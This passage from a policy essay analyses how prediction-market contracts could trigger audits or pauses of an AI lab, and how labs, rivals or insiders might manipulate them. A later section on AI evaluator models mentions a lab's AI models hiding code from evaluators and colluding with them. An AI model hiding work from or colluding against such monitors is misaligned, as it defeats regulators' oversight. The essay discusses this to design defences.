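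Lab A wouldn't know whom to bribe until the draw. If it secretly paid 20 members of the pool in advance, the chance that at least five of them would be among the nine drawn is about 1.5%. That would protect most contracts well, but a 1.5% chance of saving $2 billion is worth about $29 million, so Lab A could afford to offer each of the 20 nearly $1.5 million.

After the draw, jurors could face threats like those Emanuel Fabian received over his missile report. The court could keep their names secret until they had ruled, then publish the names and their reasoning so that investigators could look for bribes. A clerk would know the names earlier and might try to fix the draw. To prevent that, the clerk could seal a numbered list of the pool beforehand and let a public lottery choose the numbers.

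A 14-day delay between the settlement and the pause would give the court time to discover a bribe or a forged certificate, which is useful only if the court can cancel the pause. But if Lab A is allowed to work normally during those two weeks, it might finish the model that the pause was meant to stop. If the ban on larger training runs stays in place instead, a false yes could cost the company up to $154 million before the court cancels the pause.

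### What American law forbids

American law already allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", under Core Principle 3 of the Commodity Exchange Act, which CustomsMobile reproduces. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Regulatory Developments on Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* explains that exchanges must also prevent manipulation and disrupted settlements, and enforce rules against abusive trading.

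The exchange is the first to judge whether a new contract meets the rules, and it can certify the contract and list it without CFTC review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* points to guidance on the evidence an exchange should supply if the agency asks for it. An exchange that expected heavy trading in T would have a financial reason to judge the contract leniently.

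T ought to worry the CFTC because it settles on one certificate from one evaluator. In March 2026 the agency's staff drew attention to contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*.

The CFTC might block H under a different rule. It proposed the rule in June 2026 in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), and Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that it approved the final version on 4 December. The rule covers contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. The CFTC can review these contracts for 90 days and block any it finds contrary to the public interest, according to EconoTimes'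 *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). An attack that used AI to kill 1,000 people would be illegal and might well be terrorism, so H might need a special exemption from Congress.

The law also limits who may trade. On 25 February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement division warned that a trade may break exchange rules or federal law if the trader can influence the event or uses confidential information in breach of a duty, for example to an employer (Gibson Dunn, *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*, 2026). The warning should cover E's staff and the engineer at Lab A who sets up the test. Lab A itself would less clearly breach a duty to anyone by trading on its own test results, so T's rules should bar the company and its subsidiaries by name.

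Penalties can be small. Katten's *Know the Outcome Don't Trade CFTC Puts Prediction Markets on Notice* reports that Kalshi suspended an editor for two years for betting on the content of videos, and ordered the editor to pay $20,397.58. Only $15,000 of this was a penalty, and the rest was the editor's profit. That would hardly deter an engineer who could make $300,000 by choosing a slower computer for E's test. The threat of prison might deter her, but only if she were likely to be caught.

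The exchanges currently do much of the policing. NPR reports that Polymarket's team of 16 investigators was receiving hundreds of alerts a day before the 2026 midterm elections. The team investigated dozens of bets and, according to an unnamed source, referred at least two cases to the CFTC. Kalshi tried to block campaign staff from betting on elections, but at least one evaded the restriction. NPR says the CFTC itself has done little to police these markets.

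*New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets* (Revell, 2026) describes a bill introduced in June that would bar members of Congress from markets on policy and elections. T would need a similar ban for every official who can order or lift a pause. *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that two members of the House introduced a bill in November to encourage whistleblowers to report insider trading. Encouraging whistleblowers could be especially useful at Lab A, whose managers would have little reason to investigate a bet that helped the company.

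### Four degrees of authority

Most of these safeguards make an attack harder, but a government can also make one less valuable by giving the market less power. Suppose an independent audit of Lab A takes 30 days and costs the company $10 million, and auditors visit every three months whatever the market does.

| What the market can do | Lab A's gain from suppressing a true alarm | Lab A's loss from a false alarm |
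|---|---|---|
| Inform officials | Less pressure for a pause | Bad publicity |
| Oblige an agency to reply in writing | The agency can stay silent | Bad publicity and some staff time |
| Start an independent audit | About $20 million | About $10 million |
| Start a pause automatically | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The $20 million figure is based on the assumption that the next scheduled audit finds the danger and the pause then goes ahead, at most three months late. At 4% interest, postponing a $2 billion cost for three months saves $20 million. Lab A could gain much more if it used the time to finish an important model, so the agency should also be free to send auditors early.

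Even a market that only informs people is worth manipulating. The economist Rajiv Sethi told NPR that election markets can become self-fulfilling, because a belief that a candidate is losing can affect the result. Similarly, a high price for H could frighten Lab A's investors, and a low one could reassure a minister considering a pause.

A duty to reply is stronger than it may look. If H stayed above 5% for a week, the agency might have to publish its view of the risk and its planned response within 14 days. It could decide to do nothing, but it would have to give reasons that evaluators, journalists and courts could later compare with the facts.

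Limiting H to this role would also make its price more informative. In the earlier example, the chance of an incident was 8% if Lab A carried on and 2% if it paused. Suppose an audit would lead to a pause nine times out of ten. Once traders expect an audit, H is worth

0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6 cents,

so its price gets stuck near the 5-cent trigger, as it would with an automatic pause. If a written reply would lead to a pause only one time in five, H is worth

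0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 cents,

and the price can rise past 5 cents and stay there. H should therefore oblige the agency to reply but not start an audit by itself. T concerns a test score that an audit can't change, so it doesn't have this problem and can safely start one.

### A market may start a review but not lift a pause

Whichever power the government chooses, market results should only be able to add oversight, not remove it. A result may start a review, but no price or settlement should end a pause or cancel an audit.

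Lab A has the most reason to manipulate a market during a pause, when each day costs it about $11 million. If a fall in H to 5% could end the pause, Lab A could push H that low at an expected loss of about $21,000. Ending a pause too soon may also let Lab A train a dangerous model, whereas a needless audit means only a $10 million expense and a month of inconvenience.

One objection to a one-way rule is that it invites false alarms. If H could trigger audits, a rival could raise H's price from 2% to 5% at an expected loss of $12,000, cost Lab A $10 million, and repeat this after the audit. A rival who bought a false yes on T would also trigger an audit.

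Many false alarms might be worth tolerating. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so preventing an incident that would kill 1,000 people is worth about $13 billion. Audits costing $10 million each would therefore be worthwhile if one in 1,300 prevented such an incident. But this assumes that auditors stay alert, and they might search less carefully after 39 audits that found nothing.

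The government could allow the market to start only one audit every three months. Lab A could exploit that limit by pushing up the price to trigger an audit when it had nothing to hide, then working undisturbed for the rest of the quarter. The agency should therefore remain free to order audits itself. E could also spend three days repeating a few tests before the full audit began, which would catch many false alarms for far less than $10 million.

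A one-way rule may also leave a pause in place for too long. Officials will be blamed if they lift a pause shortly before a disaster, but few people will blame them if the pause delays a medical treatment by a year. The pause should therefore expire after six months unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons. Lab A cannot trigger a fixed expiry by manipulating the market price, but it will have a reason to lobby against renewal.

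### Forecasts from AI models

Abaluck would avoid many of these attacks by tying the pause to forecasts from AI models that read a company's internal records, rather than directly to a market price or settlement. But the models would also use prices from public prediction markets, so Lab A could still try to lower the forecasts by manipulating those prices. Its main targets, though, would be the records and the models themselves.

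Missing records can make the evaluators' forecasts less accurate. If Lab A ran a worrying experiment on rented computers and left it out of its research notes, the evaluators might never learn of it. Abaluck would have auditors check that the records were complete, and would punish deliberate concealment with large fines, loss of permission to train advanced models and criminal charges. Lab A's AI models might also hide code from the evaluators. Abaluck thinks regulators probably can't prevent this entirely, and would have the evaluators allow for it in their forecasts.

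Abaluck would protect the evaluators by building them on models of different origins and not telling AI companies which ones. They would run in secure systems with no outgoing internet connection, and produce only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Any sign of communication between a company's models and the evaluators would trigger an alarm and harsh penalties. These precautions are sensible, but only a few companies make models good enough for the job, so Lab A could guess the likely candidates and might have made one of them.

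Abaluck suggests that when evaluators forecast several kinds of disaster, the highest figure might count, but doesn't say how to combine different evaluators' forecasts of the same disaster. Suppose there are five evaluators and the highest forecast counts. Lab A would have to corrupt all five to avoid a pause, while a rival could trigger a pause by corrupting just one. If the median counted, either of them would have to corrupt three. The highest forecast would be a good trigger for an audit, but too easy to abuse as a trigger for a pause.

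Abaluck's scheme also departs from the one-way rule, because a fall in the forecasts could end a pause, perhaps after an extensive human audit. Lab A would therefore have a strong reason to make its records look reassuring during a pause. It would be safer to let a high forecast prolong a pause but require people to decide when a low one justifies ending it.

### Contracts T and H with safeguards

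The designer could combine the safeguards in two ways. The first keeps the automatic pause, with approved proposers and a limit of 100,000 contracts per person. The pause begins 14 days after T settles yes or H meets its price trigger, unless a court cancels it. The court can also reverse the token vote.

The second gives the market less power. Jurors drawn by lot settle any dispute about T, and a yes answer starts an audit. If the price of H is high, the agency must reply. Only the agency can order a pause, and Lab A can appeal to a court.

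| | No safeguards | Automatic pause with court review | Audit for T, reply for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's gain from a false no on T | $2 billion | $2 billion, if the court lets it stand | About $20 million |
| Rival's gain from a false yes on T | $200 million | $200 million, if the court lets it stand | About $1 million |
| Accounts Lab A needs to push H from 10% to 5% | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Lab A's expected loss on that push | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
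| Lab A's gain from that push | $2 billion | $2 billion | About $20 million |
| Who has the last word | Token holders for T, traders for H | A court | The agency, then a court |

Under the first combination, T is much safer, but only because the court can reverse the vote. H improves less. The court can cancel a pause that a rival starts by manipulating the price, but if Lab A pushes the price down, no pause begins and the court has nothing to review.

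The second combination changes the sums involved. The rival's $1 million is a tenth of what an audit costs Lab A, the same proportion as before. If token holders still settled T, the stake needed to deter a false yes would fall from $338 million to about $32 million, less than the $40 million they have committed. The stake needed to deter a false no would fall from $3.11 billion to about $62 million, which is still more than they have committed. Jurors are therefore the better choice, and they would also be harder to corrupt than before. Lab A's 1.5% chance of controlling a jury would be worth about $290,000, or $15,000 for each of the 20 people it had to bribe, and few people would risk prison for that amount.

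Short selling would become harder too. If news of an audit lowered Lab A's share price by 0.5% instead of 5%, a short seller would need a position of $5.2 billion, not $520 million, to make $26 million.

H is still easy to suppress because doing so costs $21,000, far less than the $20 million gain. The agency must therefore never treat a low price as evidence that Lab A is safe, and must carry out its scheduled audits whatever the price.

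### Could Lab A capture the regulator instead?

Each improvement to T has shifted trust from token holders to a court, an agency or a panel. The strongest objection is that a company with $2 billion at stake can capture those as well. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and use it for their own benefit. Lab A could do this without bribing anybody, by hiring the agency's former staff, funding politicians who promised to cut the agency's budget, and lobbying over who ran the juror pool.

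Alfred (2026) reported in September, in *Kalshi's Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish*, that even the prediction-market guardrails that exchanges supported had stalled. This doesn't show that Kalshi has captured anyone, since Congress fails to pass many bills for other reasons. Still, a government would have some reason for concern if it relied on the CFTC to protect T, because the agency has so far left much of the regulatory work to the exchanges.

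A captured agency can also do more damage than a captured vote. Buying a token vote settles one contract, while an agency that favours Lab A may do so in every decision it makes for years. Much of the influence would be legal, so investigators might find no violation.

But capturing an agency usually takes longer than renting tokens for a week. Officials can be identified, keep records and must answer to courts and legislatures, and a later government can replace them. Past DAO attacks also suggest that somebody should be able to intervene, because trusted parties stopped all the token takeovers that failed in Pahari and colleagues' review. Trusted parties have their own interests, but in those cases having them was better than having nobody who could intervene.

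A market can help expose a captured agency. If T settles yes and starts an audit, or H obliges the agency to reply, officials can't quietly ignore the danger. The protection is modest, especially from H, because Lab A can suppress H's price cheaply.

Adding more bodies doesn't necessarily help. If every body must approve a pause, adding one makes a false pause harder to force but also gives a lab another way to block a justified pause. Suppose the jurors, the auditors, the agency and the court must all agree, and Lab A has an independent 10% chance of capturing each. It has about a 34% chance of capturing at least one and so avoiding the pause. A rival with the same chances would have to capture all four to force a false pause, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

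The government can reduce that imbalance by giving a warning several independent ways to prompt action. E's certificate, the jurors' ruling or the agency's own suspicion should each be enough to start an audit. The auditors should publish their main findings themselves when they send them to the agency, leaving out only details that would help build a dangerous model. If the agency then declines to order a pause, someone other than Lab A should be able to ask a court to make it reconsider.
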